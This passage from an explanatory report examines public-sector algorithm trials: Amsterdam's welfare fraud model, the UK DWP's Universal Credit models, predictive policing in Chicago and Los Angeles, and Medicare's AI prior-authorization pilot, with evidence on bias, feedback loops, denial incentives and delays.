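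Lighthouse does not claim to know why the bias reversed. The correction may have suited only the earlier applicants, and chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 120 of the women and 98 of the men, a gap of 22%. A model that was equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine.

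### Why the city stopped, and what it went back to

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it, which was reasonable statistically. With the invented figures above, a test would need about 5,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and collecting that many would take more than nine months at the pilot's pace. But the extra testing would have put thousands more welfare applicants through a system that had just done worse than expected, so that the city could learn how unfair it was.

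Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The model had processed its last applications some months before the decision, so stopping protected only future applicants.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It cautioned that the total was uncertain because its own staff had done much of the work. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, for example on hiring more people to contact residents personally. The burden on applicants is harder to measure in euros, since it consisted of extra questions, document requests and possibly late payments.

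When Smart Check ended, caseworkers resumed screening. The city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said that going back to the old process was also a decision, and that it meant accepting bias too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times.

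This reply is a strong argument against the view that stopping the pilot made the system fair, but a weaker one for continuing it. The pilot had increased the number of investigations without a clear gain in accuracy, so applicants were bearing more of the burden for little in return. Van der Vliet did not dispute the finding about caseworkers. She said the Participation Council had always called the existing process discriminatory.

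De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it. Such a model's errors would do much less harm than a fraud model's, because anyone it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary offer of help.

### Britain's live test

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now trying something similar on people who already receive benefits. In November 2026 it described a limited live test of an AI model that helps select claims for review under Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP says that staff will make all the decisions, while researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. The test is a pilot rather than a shadow test, because the model's output helps determine who has to go through a review.

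The reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, check whether someone is receiving the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that they can uncover an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud.

A month earlier, DWP had given Parliament an answer that sounded quite different. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. DWP gave none of these figures. It replied on 22 October that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

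The two statements can both be true. The test may have begun after the answer, and much depends on what "directly" means. DWP describes a Targeted Case Review as a check on accuracy, but the same answer lists these reviews among the department's measures against fraud. The distinction may matter little to the claimant, since a review can also end in a demand for repayment.

DWP already had a model in full use when it gave that answer. Since 2021–22 it has used machine learning to pick out suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants waiting for their first regular one. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the analysis under freedom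 of information rules. DWP saw no immediate concern of unfair treatment, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. DWP then promised to publish its analyses of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals to a member of staff, but staff were no more likely to reject their requests. For some age groups, the model referred people more often, although those referrals were less often correct. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. DWP could not check for bias by disability, race or sex, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered its optional questions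 about these.

DWP also defines a good result differently from Amsterdam. It compares how often the model flags each group with how often those flags prove correct, and is satisfied if both rates are higher for the same group. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 people in one group, 20 of them correctly, and 50 of 1,000 in another, 5 of them correctly. DWP would count this as a good outcome because the group flagged more often also has the higher share of correct flags. But the model would have wrongly flagged 80 people in the first group and 45 in the second, which would have been a serious failure under Amsterdam's rule.

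DWP's set-up is better than Amsterdam's was in one respect. It mixes randomly chosen requests with those the model flags and does not tell staff which are which, so staff cannot simply defer to the model and DWP can compare the two groups over the same period. On that comparison, the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk. When staff approve a request that the model flagged, the delay is typically only one extra day.

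DWP told the Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, because staff rejected about 7,000 requests, though it credits its wider controls with preventing far more fraud. DWP has also piloted similar models on claims involving couples living together, self-employment, savings and housing, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. In October 2026, *DWP's approach to innovation*, a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, credited the department with piloting and refining new ideas before expanding them, but found that it had more to do to make staff feel confident about trying new things within clear boundaries.

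The one-day delay applies to advances, but a Targeted Case Review can take much longer and do much more harm, with or without AI. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. DWP knew that she had a history of suicidal thoughts, and she attempted suicide during the review. DWP began another review less than three months later, although it is supposed to wait at least six, and a further one on 12 November 2026. An official complaints examiner found that DWP had ignored her requests for support and recommended an apology and £100. DWP has since apologised and told her that she will face no more reviews.

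## Predictive policing in Chicago and Los Angeles

Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crimes will happen, or who will be involved in them, so that police can act first. Chicago tested a system that scored people, and Los Angeles tested one that scored places. Amsterdam's welfare applicants had asked the city for something and could expect it to check their claims, but people in Chicago and Los Angeles could become subjects of these tests without applying for anything. A single arrest was eventually enough to get a score in Chicago, while the Los Angeles test affected anyone living on a block that the software had picked. Both cities had stopped using these systems by the spring of 2020. The tests are better documented than most, although some of the researchers had a financial interest in the results.

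### Chicago's list of people

On 26 March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its Strategic Subject List, in a pilot meant to reduce gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is an evaluation of the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The first version of the model, built by the Illinois Institute of Technology, estimated a person's risk of being murdered from only two numbers. These were how many of the person's co-arrestees were later murdered, and how many murder victims had been arrested with any of the person's co-arrestees. Recent links counted for more, and each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. The model gave some people a risk thousands of times that of the general public, which was probably an artefact of the formula, so the developers capped the scores.

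Police headquarters then edited the list by hand, using its own intelligence. Although the model identified likely victims, the department called the people on the list "persons of interest" and let each district commander decide what to do about them. In most districts this meant more contact with officers, who visited people at home or approached them in the street. Only one district formally offered help. Its commander and a charity worker visited people to warn them that they were at risk. At some performance meetings, senior officers suggested looking for ways to detain people on the list for longer.

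The department would not let the researchers choose names at random, so they started with 17,754 people who had links to murder victims but were not on the list. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrest record, police contact and risk score. The table gives their estimates for the following year, with ranges calculated from their published standard errors.

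| Outcome | Listed people compared with matched people (1 = no difference) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.71 |
| At least one contact card (an officer's record of a stop or conversation) | 1.48 | 1.11 to 1.98 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot or killed. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that it halved the risk of being shot or raised it by three-quarters. The 426 people on the list included three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year, or less than 1% of the victims. Murders in the city fell after the pilot began, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested invented start dates from the months before.

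The clearest difference in gun crime was that police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting as people in the matched group, although this figure rests on the arrests of only nine people on the list and five in the matched group. The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That could explain the difference without any increase in shootings, but the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine people, so Saunders and colleagues could not rule out an increase. Headquarters may also have put people on the list because of intelligence that the researchers never saw, and those people may have been more likely to shoot someone anyway. The study counted arrests, not convictions, so it cannot show whether police had found the right people.

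### From 426 people to 399,412

When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department said it was already using version 5. Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The pilot results therefore came too late to influence the expansion, as also happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

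By July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people. It scored everyone police had arrested in the four years before the calculation, even for a minor offence. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the department had no identification number for victims. Version 5 based the score on a person's age at the latest arrest, the number of times they had been shot or assaulted, the trend in their involvement in crime, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, and gang membership.

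An arrest could raise the score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. The department used the scores to help choose people for a programme that connected them with social services, but those people could also face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The scores could also be a criterion for a second programme, which sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers also recorded the scores in arrest reports.

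Every officer could look up the scores, and the department shared them with the county sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors, but senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data showed that 16% were confirmed members.

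The inspector general found that the racial make-up of the people with scores matched that of the people Chicago police arrested. According to the news site The Markup (2021), the Chicago Sun-Times reported in 2017 that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence.

### How PredPol chose places

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used PredPol, software that academics had adapted from a method for forecasting earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes about 150 metres (500 feet) on each side and estimates a crime rate for each one from the date, place and type of past crimes. The idea is that some blocks always have more burglaries than others, and that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. The expected rate in a box at time *t* is

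rate = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes, of *θω*e^(−*ω* × time since the crime)

Here *μ* is the box's long-term rate, *θ* is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and *ω* determines how fast the extra risk fades. Suppose a box has one burglary every 50 days, or 0.02 a day, with *θ* = 0.2 and *ω* = 0.1 per day. Just after a burglary, the rate doubles to 0.04. A week later, half of the increase has gone. The software ranks all the boxes and gives officers a map of the top 20, which they patrol when they have spare time.

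### What the Los Angeles trial measured

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested a predictive policing algorithm in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately produced a map of 20 boxes per shift, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

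The team also ran, in effect, a shadow test in the Southwest division, checking each method's forecasts on the days when officers had the other method's map. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's and about 1% for boxes chosen at random. The algorithm also outperformed an analyst in two districts of Kent, England, where officers received neither set of forecasts.

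These figures show that the algorithm ranked places better than the analysts did, but a crime was still unlikely in any one box. The 4.7% consisted of 46 crimes over 117 days, with 40 boxes a day, so about 99 of every 100 boxes flagged for patrol had no target crime. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup reported that the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were right less than 1% of the time. The Los Angeles success rate per box was about the same, though 4.7% sounds much higher.

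Mohler and colleagues derived the trial's best-known result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, by comparing days when officers spent more time in the algorithm's boxes with days when they spent less. Each 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime, or 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division at average patrol levels. They projected that using the method across the whole department would save about $17 million a year.

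A random draw determined which map officers received, but the time they spent in the boxes depended on when they were free, and they are less likely to be free on days with a lot of crime. Some of the link between more patrolling and less crime could therefore have arisen even if the patrols deterred nobody. A direct comparison of the two maps avoids this problem and shows little difference. In the Foothill division, where officers used each map on 62 days, there were 346 target crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. In North Hollywood there were 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The trial had no days without boxes, so it can't rule out that both kinds of patrol prevented crime, but these counts give little sign that the algorithm prevented more.

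Five of the seven authors were founders or advisers of PredPol, the company that sold the software, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. They disclosed the company ties. Other trials of crime forecasting have had mixed results. Saunders and colleagues cite an earlier trial of their own that found no reduction in property crime. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe (2020) tested several kinds of patrol in predicted areas. Marked cars seemed to reduce property crime in those areas, though probably by too little to affect the city's total.

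### Arrests by race in the same trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial and found no evidence that the software made racial disparities in policing worse, which critics had expected of programs like PredPol. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes to patrol and days when analysts chose them, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes.

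Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, while total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Brantingham and colleagues point out that the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Relative to recorded crime, arrests were no more frequent in the algorithm's boxes than in the analysts' in two divisions, and less frequent in the third.

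This is the best evidence against the critics, because the random draw made the two sets of days comparable. But the experiment only compared the algorithm's patrols with patrols that analysts had planned. If the analysts' patrols already fell too heavily on Black and Latino residents, the algorithm's could have done the same without any difference showing up. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the arrests were biased in the first place. They also had no data on stops and searches, which are much more common than arrests. Two of the three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol, which they disclosed in the published version.

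They also question the earlier claim that the algorithm's patrols reduced crime more than the analysts' patrols did, because they consider the trial too imprecise to support it.

### Which neighbourhoods the software picked

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), produced with Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions that reporters had found on an unsecured server. The predictions covered 38 US police agencies, including the LAPD, between 2018 and 2021. The reporters compared the 5% of neighbourhoods with the most predictions in each jurisdiction to the jurisdiction as a whole.

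| Group | Places, out of 38, where the group's share was higher in the most-targeted neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| Black or Latino residents | 32 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households earning $45,000 a year or less | 27 |
| Households earning more than $200,000 a year | 8 |

In Decatur, Georgia, a third of the low-income households lived in two neighbourhoods that each received more than 11,000 crime predictions in almost three years. In Los Angeles, the most-targeted neighbourhoods were poorer and more Latino than the city as a whole. Neighbourhoods with more low-income households often received more predictions, but the link was weak. In the typical place, the correlation between the two was 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

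PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that these areas had more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The software used no data on race or income. But the company's founders had calculated in 2018 that if Indianapolis had used it, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They had also designed a version that spread patrols more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt that version, saying it would give less protection to the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

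That objection deserves weight, because a burglary can do more damage to a poor household than to a rich one, and a patrol that prevents it helps the household. But reported crime is an uneven measure of need. Federal surveys show that victims report only about 40% of violent crimes, and that white and better-off victims are less likely to report them. Residents also had little chance to say whether they wanted the extra patrols, and campaigners in at least six of the cities did not know that their police used the software.

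A prediction exposes residents to the police only if officers act on it, and records of whether they did are poor. Plainfield's police logged responses to fewer than 2% of predictions, but they may not have logged every visit. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrests in a predicted area were no more frequent on days with a prediction than on other days. The Markup could therefore show which residents the software targeted, but not how the predictions affected them.

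A case from Elgin, Illinois, shows how hard it is to tell whether a prediction led to an arrest. In 2020 an officer arrested Jonathan King at the housing complex where his girlfriend, Brianna Hernandez, lived with their three children. King had come to drop off money, but the complex had banned him years before. Police said they found a gun nearby, which King said was not his. Hernandez then received an eviction notice, which she blamed on the arrest. The department's predictive policing software had made 2,900 predictions for the complex in 29 months, and one of them covered the time of the arrest. The police said that other programmes had brought officers there, and nobody outside the department could check that claim.

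### How patrols can feed the forecast

Ensign and colleagues showed in their simulation that patrols can influence the forecasts that direct them. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how police assign patrols and which offences they count. Suppose that neighbourhoods A and B each have 100 offences a month, of which residents report 30. The police have ten patrols, and each discovers two further offences on average. In the first month, they send five patrols to each neighbourhood and by chance discover 11 offences in A and 9 in B. The table shows what happens next under two ways of assigning patrols.

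| How police assign the ten patrols | Offences that count | Month 1 (A and B) | Month 2 (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight to the area with more recorded crime, two to the other | Reported and discovered | 41 and 39 | 46 and 34 |
| Eight to the area with more recorded crime, two to the other | Discovered only | 11 and 9 | 16 and 4 |
| In proportion to recorded crime | Reported and discovered | 41 and 39 | 40.25 and 39.75 |
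| In proportion to recorded crime | Discovered only | 11 and 9 | 11 and 9 |

In the first row, A now seems to have a third more crime than B, although nothing about the two places has changed. A keeps the extra patrols every month after that. After a year the police have recorded 547 offences in A and 413 in B. If only discovered offences count, A appears to have four times as much crime. Sharing patrols in proportion is safer here because residents' reports gradually correct the error, which persists without them.

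PredPol ranked boxes on a map and sent officers to the top 20, which could create a feedback loop if crimes the officers found there kept those boxes at the top. Brantingham and colleagues reply that the Los Angeles trial used burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report themselves. Patrols discover few of these, so the loop would be weak. Patrols may also deter crime, which would lower the count in a box and send officers elsewhere. The danger is greater with offences that police mostly find themselves. PredPol advised departments against predicting drug crimes for this reason, but The Markup found four places that predicted them.

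None of these studies directly observed a feedback loop. The Markup found that areas with many predictions already had high arrest rates, but either a feedback loop or a real difference in crime would produce that pattern.

### Why both cities stopped, and what came next

The LAPD had used PredPol for eight years when the police commission's inspector general examined it in the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The department's data was not good enough to show how its individual programmes affected crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. Logs showed officers spending less than a minute at most of the predicted locations and more than an hour at a few.

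After the review, the LAPD ended a separate programme that singled out people it thought likely to commit crimes, Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reported. It kept PredPol. Pete White, a community organiser, objected to the police chief calling the tracking programme an experiment. He said that for his community it was a matter of having to "save our lives", according to ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*.

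The LAPD dropped PredPol in April 2020. Police chief Michel Moore attributed the decision to the city's financial crisis during the COVID-19 pandemic, not to activists' concerns, BuzzFeed News reported. He wanted to spend the hundreds of thousands of dollars PredPol would have cost on more central work, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020).

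Money also contributed to the end of the programme in Chicago, where $3.8 million in federal grants had paid for the models. The grants ended in September 2019, and the department shut the programme down on 1 November. It had made no plan to pay for the models itself and had never obtained the algorithm from the institute that built it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General had to recommend that the department delete the old scores from its databases and stop outside agencies from seeing them. Neither city appears to have had a rule for when to stop its test, and neither test ended because of a finding about harm.

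PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, closed at the end of 2023, but police forecasting has continued. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales that would help police anticipate where crime will occur and would be running by 2030. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will occur.

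## Medicare's AI review of treatment requests in six US states

The Medicare pilot that delayed Bill Curry's spinal injection began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It was still running in November 2026 and should last until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls it the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Some sources count 13 services and others 41, apparently because they group them differently.

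WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each treatment. In 2023, less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on doctors' and outpatient services went to care that needed approval in advance, according to Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. The pilot does not change which treatments Medicare covers. One of six private companies decides each request, using AI, and the companies earn money from denials. Unlike welfare claimants, the people exposed to the pilot's risks come from every income group.

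### The case for advance approval

Traditional Medicare pays doctors more when they provide more services, which gives them a reason to overtreat. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Overtreatment can also injure patients. CMS cites a study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

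Advance approval had already reduced spending elsewhere in Medicare. After CMS introduced it for five kinds of outpatient procedure, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. CMS also tried it for regular, non-emergency ambulance rides, and an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, although some patients lost their rides. This is good evidence that advance approval can save money without causing severe harm, but none of those measures would show whether patients were staying at home in pain.

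The evidence for using AI was more limited, and CMS called it "nascent". In one insurer's pilot, an automated tool processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, but that gives little indication of whether the decisions were right. In another, a model's predictions about back surgery closely matched the recommendations of a group of doctors.

The possible savings were also limited at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that few patients use the services and that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on them. That spending has grown mainly because of rising prices, which advance approval does not directly affect.

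### How a request becomes a denial

A doctor sends the contractor a request with the patient's records. The contractor's software can approve it without human help, but a clinician must review every denial. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. After a denial, the doctor can resend the request as often as necessary and ask to speak to one of the contractor's clinicians.

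A formal appeal is harder to get. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) says that appeal rights begin only after the doctor has given the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment before anyone outside the company reconsiders the decision.

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle, has a narrowing of the spine that makes standing painful. His doctor planned a minor procedure that included a steroid injection, but the injection was denied three times, according to *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026). Magnuson learned only at the third denial that AI was involved. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each denial, but clinicians may defer to the AI, as the radiologists did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

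### What a contractor earns from a denial

For each denial that stands, CMS pays the contractor

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

Here *B* is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the treatment, excluding the patient's share. The discount *d* is the proportion of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. It stops the contractor from earning money from savings that Medicare was already making. The multiplier *q* depends on the contractor's quality score, which reflects accuracy and speed. It is 1 for a score of at least 85%, 0.95 for a score from 60% to 84%, and 0.9 below that.

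Suppose that *B* is $800 and *d* is 10%. Both figures are invented.

| What happens to the request | Contractor's payment |
|---|---|
| Contractor approves it | $0 |
| Contractor denies it and has a high quality score | $180 |
| Contractor denies it and has a middling score | $171 |
| Contractor denies it and has the lowest score | $162 |
| Contractor denies it, then approves it when the doctor resubmits within 120 days | $0 |
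| Contractor denies it, but the patient or doctor wins an appeal | $0, and CMS takes back any payment already made |

If the doctor waits more than 120 days to ask again, CMS treats the request as new, and approving it does not cancel the payment for the first denial.

The quality adjustment is so small that a contractor can earn more by wrongly denying requests than by reviewing them accurately. Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 do not meet Medicare's criteria. If it denies only those 200 and earns the top quality score, it receives $36,000. If it also wrongly denies 100 others, reverses 30 of them when doctors object and earns the lowest quality score, it is paid $162 for each of the remaining 270 denials, or $43,740. In this example, the contractor earns more than an accurate one once 23 wrongful denials go unchallenged.

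Wrongful denials are not necessarily profitable, though. The extra $7,740 comes to about $77 for each of the 100, and out of that the contractor has to pay the clinicians who review the denials and handle the resubmissions. Approvals don't require a clinician. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this arrangement encourages accuracy, because a contractor gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many resubmissions it processes. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment from a contractor or remove it from the pilot.

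Much depends on how many patients and doctors give up rather than appeal a denial. A 2018 inspector general's report, which House Democrats cited in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, found that 75% of appealed denials in private Medicare plans were overturned. People probably appeal the least justified denials, so the error rate among all denials may be much lower. CMS pays the regional companies that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a denial.

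### Backlogs and denials in the first three months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*) and more than 800 others on 27 October. The second batch includes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors. Hanson describes the letters and the companies' replies.

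| State and contractor | Problem that CMS raised | Contractor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | On 6 February, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes |
| Arizona, Zyter | By 27 February, it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It had joined about a month late; the faults were technical and did not affect clinical reviews; it had met deadlines since 28 February |
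| Washington, Virtix Health | By 17 March, doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials | None released |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Its online portal, due on 5 January, was still not working on 5 February, after an extension | None released |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed its deadlines. CMS later ordered one from Virtix because its reviews took too long, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The other two contractors are Cohere Health and Humata Health, which cover Texas and Oklahoma.

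The letters are strong evidence that the launch went badly, since CMS had no reason to exaggerate the failures of its own pilot. But they cover only the first three months and do not show that anyone lost treatment they needed. CMS also set deadlines and threatened to withhold pay, which suggests that its oversight was working to some extent.

Denial figures are incomplete. According to EFF, two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These figures count requests, so a patient like Magnuson could appear three times. A high denial rate could mean that the contractor was too strict, that doctors requested unnecessary treatments, or that they left out paperwork, since contractors may deny a request for a technical error. In a June letter (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026), a group of House members asked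 CMS for the number and percentage of requests approved, denied and dismissed in each state, as well as the appeal rate. They also asked when CMS would share the findings of its first audit, which could give a better idea of how many denials were wrong.

The evidence of delay is clearer. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In March, some doctors in Ohio complained of waiting weeks for decisions, and one described watching three patients cry because they had heard nothing about a procedure for their spinal fractures. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete. The hospitals' association ran the survey, and hospitals have an interest in ending the pilot, but the doctors' complaints and CMS's own letters are also evidence of delay.

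Unfinished software caused some of these delays, regardless of how well the AI judged requests. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its system lacked some functions and that it had not had time to test the whole process with doctors. Because CMS had decided not to postpone the start, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready. That protected patients in Ohio from wrongful denials, but not from delays caused by a portal that did not work. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that some doctors in Arizona obtained Zyter's approval but then could not get paid because of a billing mismatch.

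CMS could have started with a shadow test, in which the contractors processed real requests for a few months while Medicare went on paying claims as before. CMS would have discovered that the software was unfinished and could have checked a sample of the proposed denials. Doctors would have had some extra paperwork, but no patient would have had to wait.

### Fewer treatments, but perhaps not fewer needless ones

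In October 2026 Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published a study of the pilot's first six months in the medical journal JAMA. They used electronic health records to compare how often patients received the targeted treatments in the six states and in the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than trends elsewhere would have predicted. They received the other targeted services, taken together, nearly 20% less often.

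Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that the use of services the pilot did not target showed no significant change. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall in targeted services, since a general decline in medical care would have reduced the other services too. But CMS did not choose the states at random. Levin-Scherz notes that they had long had high rates of the targeted procedures, so those rates might have fallen somewhat even without the pilot.

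The records also included patients outside Medicare, whom the pilot did not cover, so the effect on covered patients may have been larger. If half of the injections normally went to covered patients and nothing changed for everyone else, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among covered patients.

The gap between the pilot states and the rest of the country was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, and questions whether the extra work is worthwhile if it changes little about who gets care. Some of the early drop may also have come from treatment being delayed until the backlogs cleared. In those cases, Medicare would have saved nothing and the patients would have spent longer in pain.

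Neprash said the study could not answer the key question, "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Whether a 15% fall is a success or a serious harm depends on whether the missing injections would have relieved pain. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without treatment and measure their pain, mobility and later hospital use. A controlled trial that assigned doctors to the review at random would have given clearer results.

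### Who can avoid the review

Doctors do not have to ask for approval in advance. If they treat the patient first, however, they bear the cost of the treatment while Medicare holds back the payment and the contractor reviews the claim. They have 45 days to send the records, and if none arrive, Medicare denies the claim.

Since July 2026 doctors have also been able to earn an exemption from review lasting at least a year. To qualify, a doctor must have made at least ten requests within an assessment period of no more than a year and had at least 90% of them approved. Contractors may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. The exemption spares reliable doctors a lot of paperwork, but doctors who seldom offer these treatments may never make ten requests in one period, so their patients would remain subject to review.

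Patients have fewer options. They can go without the treatment, travel to a state outside the pilot, as Curry was considering, or join Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. WISeR does not apply to Medicare Advantage, but many of its plans require advance approval for a wider range of services.

There is no good evidence yet on whether the pilot affects poorer patients more. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that it delays care for the patients who need it most, but this refers to medical need, not income. The rules give some reason to expect a difference by income, because richer patients can more easily travel to another state, pay for an injection themselves or risk being billed before a formal appeal. CMS could check this by publishing the numbers of denials, delays and abandoned requests by patients' income or the average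 income of their neighbourhood.

### Attempts in Congress to end the pilot

CMS is running WISeR under a law that lets it waive some Medicare rules for pilots. It announced the pilot in a notice that it did not formally submit to Congress. Four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether that was lawful. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, GAO concluded that the notice was a rule and that the government should have sent it to Congress before it took effect.

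The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that participation in its pilots was voluntary. GAO agreed that participation was voluntary for the contractors but said it was "largely involuntary" for doctors. It also found that the notice in effect transferred decisions on certain claims to companies whose pay depends on reducing Medicare's spending. GAO did not find that the pilot had harmed patients, and said the effect on decisions was still unclear.

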